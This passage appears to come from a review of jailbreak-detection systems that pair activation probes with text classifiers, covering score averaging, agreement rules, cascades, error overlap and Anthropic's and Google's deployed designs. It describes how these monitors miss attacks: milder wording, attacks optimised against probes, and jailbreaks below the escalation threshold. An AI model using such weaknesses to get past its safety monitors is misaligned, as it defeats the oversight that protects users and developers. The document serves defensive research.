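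Developers can often average logits instead of estimating these ratios. If a detector is calibrated, meaning that 70% of the exchanges it scores at 0.7 are harmful, its logit equals λ plus a constant that depends on how common jailbreaks are. Averaging two calibrated logits therefore gives the same decisions as adding the ratios, once developers adjust the threshold.

Poor calibration breaks this equivalence. For example, a detector whose logits are twice as large as they should be gets twice the weight it should. Correlated scores can make the sum count the same misleading evidence twice, as when an unusual chemical name in a harmless question raises both scores. Independence also fails in the second case in the table above, where a jailbreak that raises one score leaves the other unchanged, so the average caught fewer jailbreaks there than the either-flags rule did.

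Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested a weighted average of logits,

*z* = α*z*₁ + (1 − α)*z*₂,

with every system set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Averaging the probe with a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a much lower attack success rate than either alone. It also did better than averaging two text classifiers. The team chose α for each pair on the test data, which would tend to flatter the results. But equal weights were nearly as good for the probe and the text classifier, so the choice of α probably made little difference.

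Weights learned from data can correct some problems with simple addition, as *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) found for computer-security alerts. One of its methods added log-likelihood ratios as if the signals were independent, and another trained a model on the signals to make the final decision. On new test runs, the trained model detected 70% of attacks, compared with 42% for the simple sum. However, the sum had slightly higher average precision (0.80 compared with 0.77), which measures performance across all thresholds.

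The same study also supports giving more weight to a flag from a detector that rarely raises one. Its "noisy-OR" method, a softer version of the either-flags rule, combines probabilities as 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) and so on. This method detected 62% of attacks with 290 false alarms a day. Giving more weight to rare signals reduced the false alarms to 30 a day with no loss of detection.

### Published tests with text detectors and probes

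No published work appears to have tested a strict agreement rule for a text detector paired with an activation probe. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested averaging, and Karne tested both averaging and a rule that flags an input when either detector does.

Karne's study comes closest, because it compares both rules for all 21 pairs of its seven detectors at a combined false-alarm rate of 1%. To average two detectors, Karne converted each score to its rank among the harmless prompts and averaged the ranks. The table shows, for four of the pairs, how many of the 344 requests went unflagged.

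| Guard model and probe | Guard model alone | Probe alone | Either flags | Average of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, linear | 245 | 270 | 274 | 225 |
| WildGuard, attention | 177 | 259 | 205 | 194 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, linear | 153 | 270 | 218 | 181 |
| Llama Guard 3, attention | 321 | 259 | 293 | 304 |

Twelve of the 21 pairs combine a guard model with an activation-based detector. The either-flags rule did not miss fewer requests than the better detector alone in any of these pairs. Averaging missed fewer only in the three pairs that included Qwen3Guard, which was about as good as the activation-based detectors. In the other nine pairs, one detector was clearly stronger, and giving the weaker one equal weight made the result worse. The averaging also used ranks, which discard information because every score higher than all the harmless requests' scores gets the same rank.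 The results are therefore a weaker test of averaging than Anthropic's, which used logits.

Karne's figures also give a rough idea of how much the false alarms overlap. With each detector set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the either-flags rule flagged 1.7% to 1.9% in these twelve pairs. The two detectors' false alarms must therefore have coincided on about 0.1% to 0.3% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.01% if they had been independent. That corresponds to a φ of roughly 0.1 to 0.3, so the example's value of 0.3 is at the high end.

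The same arithmetic gives an estimate for the missing agreement rule. At their separate 1% thresholds, Qwen3Guard caught 99 of the 344 requests, the attention probe caught 85, and at least one of them caught 125. About 59 requests were therefore caught by both, with false alarms on about 0.3% of harmless prompts. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, Qwen3Guard alone caught only 42 and the probe 47, so agreement seems to have worked well for this pair. For WildGuard and the same probe, agreement would have caught about 70, also at about 0.3%. WildGuard alone caught 46 at 0.1% and 123 at 0.5%, so agreement offered no clear benefit for that pair. These estimates may be slightly high, because the model answered some requests in more than one wording and the two detectors may have flagged different wordings of the same request.

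Some cascades amount to an agreement rule with unequal thresholds. For example, Anthropic's earlier cascade of two text classifiers blocked an exchange only if both flagged it. The first classifier's low threshold limited the number of jailbreaks it missed, but left the second classifier to filter out most of the false alarms.

### Sending disagreements to a stronger judge

In the correlated example, the detectors disagree on about 21,300 of the million exchanges, of which about 18 are jailbreaks. If a stronger judge decided these cases, catching 90% of the jailbreaks and flagging 5% of the harmless exchanges, the whole system would miss about 15 jailbreaks and raise about 5,400 false alarms. The either-flags rule would miss 14 jailbreaks but raise 25,600 false alarms.

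The judge would process only 2.1% of the traffic, but it could not correct the 14 misses and 4,400 false alarms that both detectors made. Its assumed accuracy is also optimistic, because exchanges on which the two detectors disagree are probably harder than average.

*CT0* tested a similar approach with a single fast detector, sending a prompt to a slower judge when the detector's score was between 0.3 and 0.7. About 34% of the test prompts went to the judge.

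| | Harmful requests caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fast detector, threshold 0.3 | 88.9% | 6.7% |
| Fast detector, threshold 0.2 | 95.5% | 16.2% |
| Fast detector, with a judge for uncertain cases | 94.4% | 14.8% |
| Judge on every prompt | 96.6% | 14.3% |

The combination cut use of the judge by about two thirds, but it was hardly better than lowering the fast detector's threshold. The two options differed by only three false alarms on 210 harmless prompts. A judge is worth using only if it is clearly more accurate than the first detectors on the cases it receives.

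### What a disagreement can mean

When only one detector flags an exchange in ordinary traffic, the flag is usually a false alarm. In the correlated example, about one in 500 exchanges flagged only by the text detector is a jailbreak, compared with about one in 2,500 flagged only by the probe.

When only the text detector flags an exchange, a common cause is probably alarming words in a harmless question. The probe may also have missed a real attack, perhaps because the harmful part was short and the probe averaged its scores over a long prompt. A deliberate attack on the probe could produce the same disagreement. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), an attack optimised against a probe reduced the probe's detection rate from 100% to 47.5%, while a separate text classifier's rate fell only from 62.5% to 60%.

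When only the probe flags an exchange, the cause may be technical vocabulary, or an encoding that the protected model can read and the text detector can't. The probe may also have detected that the model is about to refuse. Mishra and colleagues describe an activation-based score as a mixture:

*s* = *aJ* + *bP* + noise,

where *J* reflects how harmful the request is and *P* reflects how likely the model is to refuse it. If *b* is large, a harmless request that the model wrongly refuses gets a high score, and a harmful one that the model is willing to answer gets a low score.

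Their tests suggest that *b* can be large. Probes on the activations just before the reply caught 44% of reworded harmful prompts, while the model's refusals caught 32% at the same false-alarm rate. But the probes' scores closely followed each model's decision to refuse, and part of the probes' advantage came from refusals that the automatic check missed. Blocking an exchange that only such a probe has flagged may therefore change little, because the model would have refused anyway. A developer can test this by collecting the model's replies to a sample of prompts that only the probe flagged.

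Disagreements between the detectors can be useful even when the system doesn't act on them immediately. Reviewers can look for new attacks among them, although in the example they would have to read about 1,200 disputed exchanges to find one jailbreak. Starting with the highest combined scores should make the search faster. Reviewers still need a random sample to estimate how often each detector is wrong.

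Exchanges on which the two detectors disagree make good training examples, since one detector is wrong about each of them. The labels should come from people or a stronger judge, because a probe trained on the text detector's outputs may learn its errors, and the two would then make the same mistakes more often.

Finally, a developer can track how often the detectors disagree, which requires no labelling. A sudden rise in flags from the probe alone could mean that a new group of users is asking unfamiliar questions, or that an update to the protected model has changed the activations. It could also mean a new kind of attack, but only a large one would be noticeable. In the example, the text detector flags about 5,600 exchanges per million that the probe does not, and chance would typically move that number up or down by about 75. A hundred new jailbreaks caught only by the text detector would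 therefore be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

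## Evidence that text detectors and probes make different mistakes

*Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 workshop paper, compared simple probes with strong text classifiers. According to its abstract, the probes were about as accurate as the classifiers and held up better against attackers, and the two methods' errors were uncorrelated. The abstract gives no figures and doesn't specify whether the errors were misses, false alarms or both.

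A test set that mixes jailbreaks with harmless exchanges can hide overlap between the two detectors' errors. Suppose half the exchanges are jailbreaks. The text detector misses 20% of them and flags 4% of the harmless exchanges, while the probe misses 4% and flags 20%. Each detector is wrong on 12% of the whole set, so their errors are uncorrelated overall if both are wrong on 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.44% of exchanges. If their errors were independent within each half, both would be wrong on only 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.8%. The detectors could therefore share 1.8 times as many misses and false alarms as expected by chance and still have an overall correlation of zero.

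### Anthropic's ensemble experiment

The averaging experiment that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues published in January 2026 used the roughly 7,000 red-team exchanges from their tests of probe design, each cut to at most 20,000 tokens. The threshold was the usual 0.1% refusals on WildChat. The detectors were the probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and two text classifiers, one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other from an internal model about a third as large.

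The probe and the larger text classifier together had the lowest attack success rate, while averaging the two text classifiers helped much less. To find out why, the team measured how similarly each pair of detectors ranked the jailbreak attempts. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which for *n* exchanges without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*ᵢ² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d*ᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of exchange *i*. It is 1 if both detectors put the exchanges in the same order, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The correlation was lower between the probe and the larger text classifier than between the two text classifiers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues conclude that the probe seems to use signals that complement those of the text classifiers, even though all three learned from the same kind of data.

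This is more surprising because the probe was trained on labels from another text classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. A probe that copied those labels perfectly would have made all of that classifier's mistakes. But the other two text classifiers appear to have been trained on the original yes-or-no labels, so the difference in labels may itself have lowered the correlation.

### From rank correlation to shared mistakes

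A correlation over all attempts may reveal little about the few that a detector misses. Only about 1.4% of the attacks, or roughly 100 of the 7,000, succeeded against the probe. In the invented example below, each detector ranks ten jailbreaks from the lowest score (1) to the highest (10) and misses the two it ranks lowest.

| | Ranks of the ten jailbreaks | Correlation with text detector | Misses shared with text detector |
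|---|---|---|---|
| Text detector | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | | |
| Probe A | 1, 2, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 | −0.02 | Both |
| Probe B | 3, 4, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0.90 | None |

Probe A has almost no correlation with the text detector but misses the same two jailbreaks as it does. Probe B has a very high correlation with the text detector but misses different ones. Real scores are unlikely to be this extreme, but a low rank correlation doesn't guarantee that two detectors miss different jailbreaks. Random noise can also lower the correlation, and averaging the detectors' scores reduces noise even when both rely on the same signals.

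The drop in attack success is better evidence because the team measured it at a fixed false-alarm rate. It shows that the two scores together contain more useful information than either alone. However, the drop could come from the scores differing on jailbreaks or on harmless exchanges. If they differ on jailbreaks, fewer jailbreaks get a very low average. If they differ on harmless exchanges, fewer of those get a very high average, so the developer can lower the threshold without causing more false alarms.

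Either effect can be large. Suppose each detector misses 1.4% of jailbreaks and flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges, and all the scores are normally distributed with the same spread. The table shows how many jailbreaks the plain average of the two scores would miss at the same 0.1% false-alarm rate.

| Correlation of scores on jailbreaks | Correlation of scores on harmless exchanges | Jailbreaks missed by the average |
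|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0% |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.06% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.07% |

A developer who measures only attack success would see almost no difference between the last two cases, but the agreement rule removes far more false alarms in one than in the other. At the original thresholds, requiring agreement would remove 99.9% of each detector's false alarms if the scores on harmless exchanges were independent, but only a little over half if they had a correlation of 0.9.

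Anthropic measured the correlation on jailbreak attempts, so the result is evidence about missed jailbreaks. The best clue about false alarms is that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. The probe alone must have flagged at least the excess, and a rule requiring both detectors to agree would clear those requests. We can't estimate from this how many of the text classifier's own false alarms the probe would clear.

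The attacks were also fixed in advance and covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attacker who knows about the detectors can change how much their mistakes overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that one adaptive attack got past a probe in all 300 attempts.

### Activations or a different model

Anthropic's probe differed from the text classifiers in several ways. It used activations from a different and probably larger model, had a much simpler design, and was trained on different labels and fewer examples. Any of these differences could have changed which attacks it missed.

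Text classifiers can make quite different mistakes from one another without using activations at all. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compared several generative language models with RoBERTa, an older model that classifies text but doesn't generate it. The study measured the overlap between the sets of errors *E*ₐ and *E*ᵦ made by two models as

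*J* = |*E*ₐ ∩ *E*ᵦ| / |*E*ₐ ∪ *E*ᵦ|,

which is the number of documents both models got wrong divided by the number at least one got wrong. RoBERTa's average overlap with the generative models was 0.24 on one task and 0.27 on another. The generative models overlapped about 2.2 times as much with one another.

Using a different model doesn't make the errors independent, though. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images. The average correlation between errors was 0.67 for models from the same family and 0.53 for models from different families. By one estimate, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

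The results from *When Benchmarks Lie* also show how much text detectors can differ. If one detector catches a larger share of the same attacks than another, the difference between the two shares is the minimum share that only the better detector caught. The table gives this minimum for two pairs of detectors.

| | Llama Guard and the probe | Llama Guard and PromptGuard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 30.6% caught only by the probe | 19.6% caught only by PromptGuard 2 |
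| Openly harmful requests | 32.7% caught only by Llama Guard | 60.7% caught only by Llama Guard |
| Attempts to extract secrets | 53.5% caught only by the probe | 84.8% caught only by PromptGuard 2 |

The probe and Llama Guard clearly made different mistakes. But on two of the three kinds of attack, the two text detectors differed even more from each other in their mistakes, probably because their developers trained them for different purposes.

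In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe needs the protected model's original computations. They trained detectors to predict whether a model had changed its answer because of a user's hint. One detector used the model's internal states from the original conversation, and the others used states that the same model computed while processing an altered copy. The table gives each detector's AUROC.

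| Source of the internal states | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversation | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Same conversation, extra system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Same text, pasted into one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased conversation | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

Using the original computations improved AUROC on every model, but by at most 0.014 over the best alternative. The benefit was often larger on examples where a paraphrase would have changed the correct label. The detectors were small trainable additions to the model, which can extract more information than a linear probe can. They also predicted the model's own behaviour, a task for which its original computations should be especially useful. The benefit may be smaller for judging whether an exchange is harmful, since that depends more on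 the text.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tested probes for invented facts on five language models. A probe on one model could check text written by another, typically with an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on text the first model wrote.

A probe on the protected model may therefore be useful mainly because it adds a capable model's interpretation of the text with little extra compute. A text detector built on the same model might provide much of the same benefit, but it would need far more compute.

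Mishra and colleagues compared activations with text using the same training examples. They trained probes on the activations at the last token of the user's request, and classifiers on sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a small separate model produces to summarise a text. Across 15 protected models, the probes did about as well as the embedding classifiers. A classifier based on word frequencies did better than Latent Guard, the simplest of the activation-based detectors, on every model. The similar accuracy of the probes and embedding classifiers gives no sign that these activations contained much extra information about harm, although the two could still make different mistakes.

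The study also tested whether a probe's score contains information about the particular model. For two models A and B, Mishra and colleagues took the prompts that one refused and the other answered. They let π_AB be the AUROC with which A's score predicts A's refusals on those prompts, and π_BA the same for B. They then calculated

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1.

A text detector gives a prompt the same score whichever model it protects. A refuses exactly the prompts that B answers, so for a text detector π_BA equals 1 − π_AB and Π is 0. A score based only on each model's own probability of starting with a refusal had a Π of 0.45 to 0.49.

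Scores taken at the end of the request were largely the same across models, while those taken just before the reply followed each model's own decision to refuse. So the information a text detector lacked seems to have been mostly about refusals, which is of limited use for catching requests the model is willing to answer.

Anthropic's experiment would need extra pairs to separate these explanations. The table lists possible partners for the text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5.

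| Partner | Conclusion if the pair did as well as the original |
|---|---|
| Text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 | A different base model is enough |
| Probe on Claude Haiku 4.5, processing the same text | A probe helps even with the same base model |
| Probe on another large model, processing the same text | The protected model's own activations are unnecessary |
| Second classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, trained from a new random start | Averaging out random variation is enough |

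Anthropic already had the first of these partners, because it labelled the probe's training data. The reported combinations used only the probe and the two smaller text classifiers.

### Head-to-head comparisons

Several studies have found that a probe is more accurate than a text detector. Liu, He and colleagues describe a detector called Sentinel in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026). They train a small neural network on the last token's activations at each layer, discard layers that give nearly the same information, and combine the rest into one score. They report that Sentinel outperformed Llama Guard 3 on seven open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and that it missed half as many harmful prompts as the models' own refusals did.

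Liu and colleagues call their method complementary, meaning that the layers complement one another. Some of their test sets, such as I2P, contain prompts for image generators, which are an unusual test for a guard model trained on conversations.

*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) tested whether the reasoning a model writes before answering can predict a harmful answer. A linear probe on the activations had higher F1 scores than the best text classifiers across several models and benchmarks. The text classifiers seemed to rely on harmful content in the reasoning, which was not always followed by a harmful answer. This could plausibly lead the two kinds of detector to make different mistakes, but F1 scores don't measure how often they do.

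Suppose a text detector misses 20 of 100 jailbreaks and a probe misses 10. Both could miss anywhere from 0 to 10 of the same jailbreaks. Adding the text detector to the probe catches nothing new if they share 10 misses, and the two together catch all 100 jailbreaks if they share none. A more accurate probe leaves fewer misses for a text detector to catch.

Two detectors with equal average accuracy can still make different mistakes. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested a simple activation-based score and a word-frequency classifier on 11 datasets, leaving each one out of training in turn. Both had a mean AUROC of 0.728. But on legal questions, the activation-based score had an AUROC of 0.549 and the word-frequency classifier had 0.865. On regulatory compliance cases, the activation-based score had 0.783 and the word-frequency classifier had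 0.523.

Detectors that differ this much can still share a weakness, and combining them would not correct a mistake they all make. In the same study, Sadhu and colleagues tested whether guard models and activation probes could judge if a case broke a written rule. Deleting the rule or replacing it with another did not change the detectors' accuracy. Some of the guard models never receive the rule. One that does usually cited the right clause, but it barely changed its verdict when the researchers replaced that clause with one that allowed the conduct.

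Measuring whether text detectors and probes make different mistakes also requires labels that come from neither of them. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, the probes for harmful text learned to predict Llama Guard 3's verdicts. A test against those verdicts counts every disagreement as the probe's mistake, even when Llama Guard was wrong.

### Overlap on open models

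No published study appears to have repeated Anthropic's rank-correlation test on an open model. Karne comes closest, with Gemma 4 31B as the protected model. In 15 of the 21 pairs of detectors, both detectors missed the same requests more often than they would if their errors were independent.

The reported counts are enough to estimate φ, the correlation between two detectors' misses, for some pairs. The table uses the 344 requests from Karne's main test, with each detector set to flag 1% of harmless prompts.

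| Pair | Missed by guard model | Missed by activation-based detector | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard and Latent Guard | 153 | 261 | 116 | 118 | 0.03 |
| WildGuard and attention probe | 177 | 259 | 133 | about 162 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3Guard and attention probe | 245 | 259 | 184 | about 219 | 0.51 |

The misses of gpt-oss-safeguard and Latent Guard were almost independent, but adding Latent Guard was no better than lowering gpt-oss-safeguard's threshold. To be worth adding, a second detector has to be accurate enough as well as make different mistakes.

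A detector can also make different mistakes because it has learned something other than harm. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested an early-layer probe that separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of only 0.643. It separated two collections of harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.866, so it was largely detecting a prompt's topic or source.

Karne attributes much of the overlap to wording. Each request had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version with the same intent. The table shows how often the detectors flagged the indirect and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests.

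| Detector | Indirect wording | Blunt wording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 76% |
| Linear probe | 43% | 94% |
| Attention probe | 45% | 99% |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 87% |

Both kinds of detector depended heavily on blunt wording, so milder wording got past both. The guard model least affected by wording, gpt-oss-safeguard, also had the least overlap in the previous table.

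Karne then left the text alone and added the average difference in activations between blunt and indirect requests to Qwen3Guard's activations. With this change, Qwen3Guard flagged 100% of the indirect requests that the protected model had answered, up from 26%. Training can reduce the weakness. After Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests at every level of bluntness, it caught 89% of new requests that the protected model would answer, up from 24%.

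These φ values may not apply to other attacks. Karne chose the 344 requests because softer wording had changed the protected model's behaviour, which is likely to weaken a probe that depends on refusal signals. Anthropic's red-teamers used a wider range of disguises, some of which may affect a text detector and a probe differently.

False alarms are probably hardest to avoid on harmless requests about dangerous topics. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) used language models to generate pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate, such as spreading malware and analysing it for an authorised investigation. Schwarz then reviewed and labelled every pair by hand. The activation probes, one for each of five models, were trained on ordinary harmful and harmless requests, with thresholds meant to catch about 95% of the harmful ones. On the main set of 70 pairs, they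 caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

Word-frequency classifiers trained on the same data also became less accurate on the pairs. If a probe and a guard model share this problem, requiring both to flag a request would still flag many legitimate requests from researchers and security staff. But word-frequency classifiers are much simpler than guard models, and Schwarz found that training on labelled pairs restored the distinction for the three models tested. Counting the legitimate requests that both a guard model and a probe flag across all of the study's 450 pairs would measure the overlap directly.

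## Systems in use that combine a probe with a text classifier

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of a production system that pairs a probe with a text classifier. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built it to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The system is a cascade in which the probe checks every exchange and the text classifier checks only those whose probe score is high enough.

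### How an exchange passes through Anthropic's system

The probe keeps a running score over the user's prompt and then over the reply as Claude writes it. If the score never passes an escalation threshold, the text classifier doesn't run and the user gets the full reply.

If the score does pass the threshold, the system sends the exchange to an exchange classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two logits:

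*z*_final = 0.55 *z*_probe + 0.45 *z*_classifier.

It refuses the exchange if the result is above a second threshold. The table shows four invented exchanges, with an escalation threshold of 1 and a refusal threshold of 2.

| Exchange | Probe's logit | Classifier's logit | Combined logit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −4 | −0.15 | Allowed |
| B | 5 | −1 | 2.30 | Refused |
| C | 1.4 | 4 | 2.57 | Refused |
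| D | 0.4 | Not run (would be 8) | None (would be 3.82) | Allowed |

Exchange A might be a toxicologist's question full of technical terms. The probe's score is high, but the classifier's is low enough that the system does not refuse. The classifier also rates exchange B as probably harmless, with a logit of −1 (a 27% probability of harm), but the probe's score is so high that the combined logit stays above 2 and the system refuses.

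To overrule the probe in this example, the classifier's logit has to be below

(2 − 0.55 *z*_probe) / 0.45.

That is 0.78 for exchange A and −1.67 for exchange B. For each extra point on the probe's logit, the classifier's logit has to be about 1.2 points lower.

Under a strict agreement rule, with a threshold of 2 for each detector, the system would instead allow all four exchanges. The classifier doesn't flag B, and the probe doesn't flag C. Anthropic's earlier cascade of two text classifiers in effect required agreement with unequal thresholds. With thresholds of 1 and 2, a system using that rule would refuse C but not B.

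The newer system uses the probe's score twice, first to decide whether to escalate and then as part of the final score. This fits the team's earlier findings that a probe and a text classifier ranked jailbreaks less similarly than two text classifiers did, and that averaging the probe's and the classifier's scores worked better than using either alone.

### Jailbreaks that the probe doesn't escalate

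Exchange D would have received the highest classifier score in the table, but the classifier never processes it. In this respect the system works like an agreement rule, because a low probe score is enough to let an exchange through. If the probe escalates a share *r* of jailbreaks and the second stage refuses a share *c* of those, the system catches a share *rc* of all jailbreaks. With *r* at 98% and *c* at 99%, it catches 97%, and a perfect second stage would raise that only to 98%.

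The escalation threshold can be low because a mistaken escalation uses some compute but doesn't by itself cause a refusal. When Anthropic ran the system on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the text classifier, and the system refused 0.05% of all exchanges. The classifier cleared more than 99% of the exchanges it received, which kept false alarms low.

We don't know how many jailbreaks the production probe fails to escalate. In the team's offline tests, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against a probe working alone. With a threshold low enough to escalate 5.5% of traffic, a probe should miss fewer of those attacks. But the probe in those tests used Claude Sonnet 4's activations, and new attacks may be harder to detect.

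### The offline test of the cascade

Before building the production system, the team tested a similar cascade on the red-team exchanges from their other offline experiments. If the probe's score exceeded a threshold, the cascade averaged the probe's logit with that of the text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Otherwise it used the probe alone. Raising the threshold reduced compute because the text classifier ran less often.

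At one setting, the cascade stopped more attacks than the text classifier alone while using about 100 times less compute. The text classifier uses nearly all of the cascade's compute, so it must have run on only about 1% of the traffic. The production system escalates 5.5%, so it should use about 18 times less compute than running the same classifier on everything. Anthropic apparently chose to use more compute in production than seemed necessary in the offline test. A lower escalation threshold gives some protection against attacks that differ from those in the test set.

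### Compute and refusals on real traffic

The team ran the production system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores real exchanges without acting on the scores. The table compares the results with the earlier cascade of two text classifiers. The compute figures are relative to Anthropic's older system, which filtered prompts and replies separately.

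| | Two text classifiers | Probe, then text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Protected model | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Traffic sent to the second stage | About 10% | About 5.5% |
| Relative computing cost | 27.8% | 3.5% |
| Share of real traffic refused | 0.036% | 0.050% |
| Red-team queries | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 5 | 1 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 0.9 | 0.5 |

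The new system uses about an eighth of the compute of the earlier cascade. In that cascade, the small text classifier that checked every exchange accounted for about 77% of the cost. The probe removes almost all of this, and sending 5.5% of traffic to the second stage instead of 10% nearly halves the rest:

27.8% × 0.23 × (5.5/10) ≈ 3.5%.

The new system uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier, whose relative compute use was 150%. Only part of this saving comes from the probe and the cascade, because the newer text classifier, with its engineering improvements, already used about a third as much compute as the exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that the whole system would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with the 23.7% that the original filters added to the model they protected.

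The saving may have come with more refusals. The new system refused 0.050% of exchanges, compared with 0.036% for the earlier cascade. The probe could be the reason. It flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers in offline tests, and it has slightly more than half the weight in the final score. However, the earlier cascade's figure comes from its first week in use, on a different model, so a difference in what users asked could also explain the gap.

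Anthropic describes the new rate as an 87% drop from the original system, which refused an extra 0.38% of traffic. Most of that improvement came before the probe was added. A version of the original design that the company rebuilt for comparison, with separate prompt and reply filters, refused only 0.073%, and the new system's rate is 32% lower than that.

### Results from paid attackers

Anthropic also paid red-teamers to attack the production system, offering up to $35,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all eight test questions. The red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, but no attack got sufficiently detailed answers to every question.

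This was the lowest rate of vulnerabilities among the four systems Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared, but one vulnerability is too few to show that the probe made the system more robust. If the new system and the earlier cascade were equally vulnerable, and their six vulnerabilities fell at random across their 767,000 queries, the new system would have one or none about half the time. The same calculation comparing the new system with the older separate filters gives about 15%. The results are good evidence that adding the probe didn't make the system much weaker, which matters because the system needed so much less compute with the probe.

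The time it took to find the vulnerability is also hard to interpret, because a single discovery can't give a reliable average. It took 30 hours, which is longer than the quickest discovery on any of the other systems but shorter than the earlier cascade's average of 33 hours.

The tests also changed between systems. For the two cascades, the company replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria, and increased the rewards for attacks that worked on all the questions. These changes probably made the testers more effective, so the comparison with the older systems may understate the improvement.

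Anthropic designed the system, ran the tests and graded the results. The UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI also attacked versions of the system, but the paper doesn't give their results separately. Independent results would be valuable because the paid programme missed universal jailbreaks that outside experts found for the earlier cascade. Its failure to find one for the new system is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

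### Google's cascade for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues pair their probe for cyberattack requests with one of the Gemini text classifiers they tested alongside it. Their cascade has two thresholds, *t*₀ and *t*₁:

- If the probe's score is below *t*₀, the system allows the prompt.
- If the score is above *t*₁, the system flags the prompt.
- If the score is between them, Gemini decides.

Gemini's verdict replaces the probe's instead of being averaged with it. Google's cascade also flags prompts with high probe scores without running Gemini, so it can't correct the false alarms that the probe scores highest. Suppose the probe gives a harmless prompt a logit of 5 and the text classifier gives it −6. With Anthropic's weights, the combined logit is 0.05, so the system in the example above would allow the prompt. With *t*₁ at 4, Google's cascade would flag it. Both designs let through any attack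 with a low enough probe score.

To choose the thresholds, the team starts from a system that sends everything to Gemini and then works out which prompts the probe could handle instead. Suppose the probe clears the *j* lowest-scoring prompts and flags the *k* highest-scoring ones. The change in total error is *L*(*j*) + *R*(*k*), where

*L*(*j*) = Σ (error if the probe clears the prompt − error if Gemini decides), over the *j* lowest,

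*R*(*k*) = Σ (error if the probe flags the prompt − error if Gemini decides), over the *k* highest.

The two sums don't affect each other. The team can therefore widen whichever end adds the least error for each Gemini call it saves, and repeat this until the probe handles everything. This produces a curve of the lowest error at each level of spending.

Handing prompts to the probe can also reduce the error, making the cascade more accurate than the language model it uses. Suppose the probe clears the 900 lowest-scoring prompts, including two attacks, and Gemini would make five mistakes on the same prompts. If all mistakes count equally, *L*(900) is 2 − 5 = −3.

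The table gives the weighted error of each detector alone.

| Detector | Weighted error |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% |
| Probe (rolling attention) | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% |

The probe costs over 10,000 times less to run than the language models. When the cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it had a lower error than either Flash or the probe alone. Beyond the best setting, sending more prompts to Flash increased the error. Flash also worked better with the probe than the more expensive Pro did at every level of spending.

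Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. If every prompt costs the same to check, that would correspond to sending only 2% of prompts to Flash, not 8%, so the two figures probably come from different settings.

The advantage over Flash is uncertain. The confidence intervals of most settings overlap, and the team chose the best settings using the test data, which tends to make their results look slightly better than they are. The evidence for the saving in compute is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

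Google has put probes that detect cyberattack requests into public versions of Gemini, and the team writes that this research informed the decision. The paper doesn't say that those products use the cascade.

### An earlier cascade for high-stakes conversations

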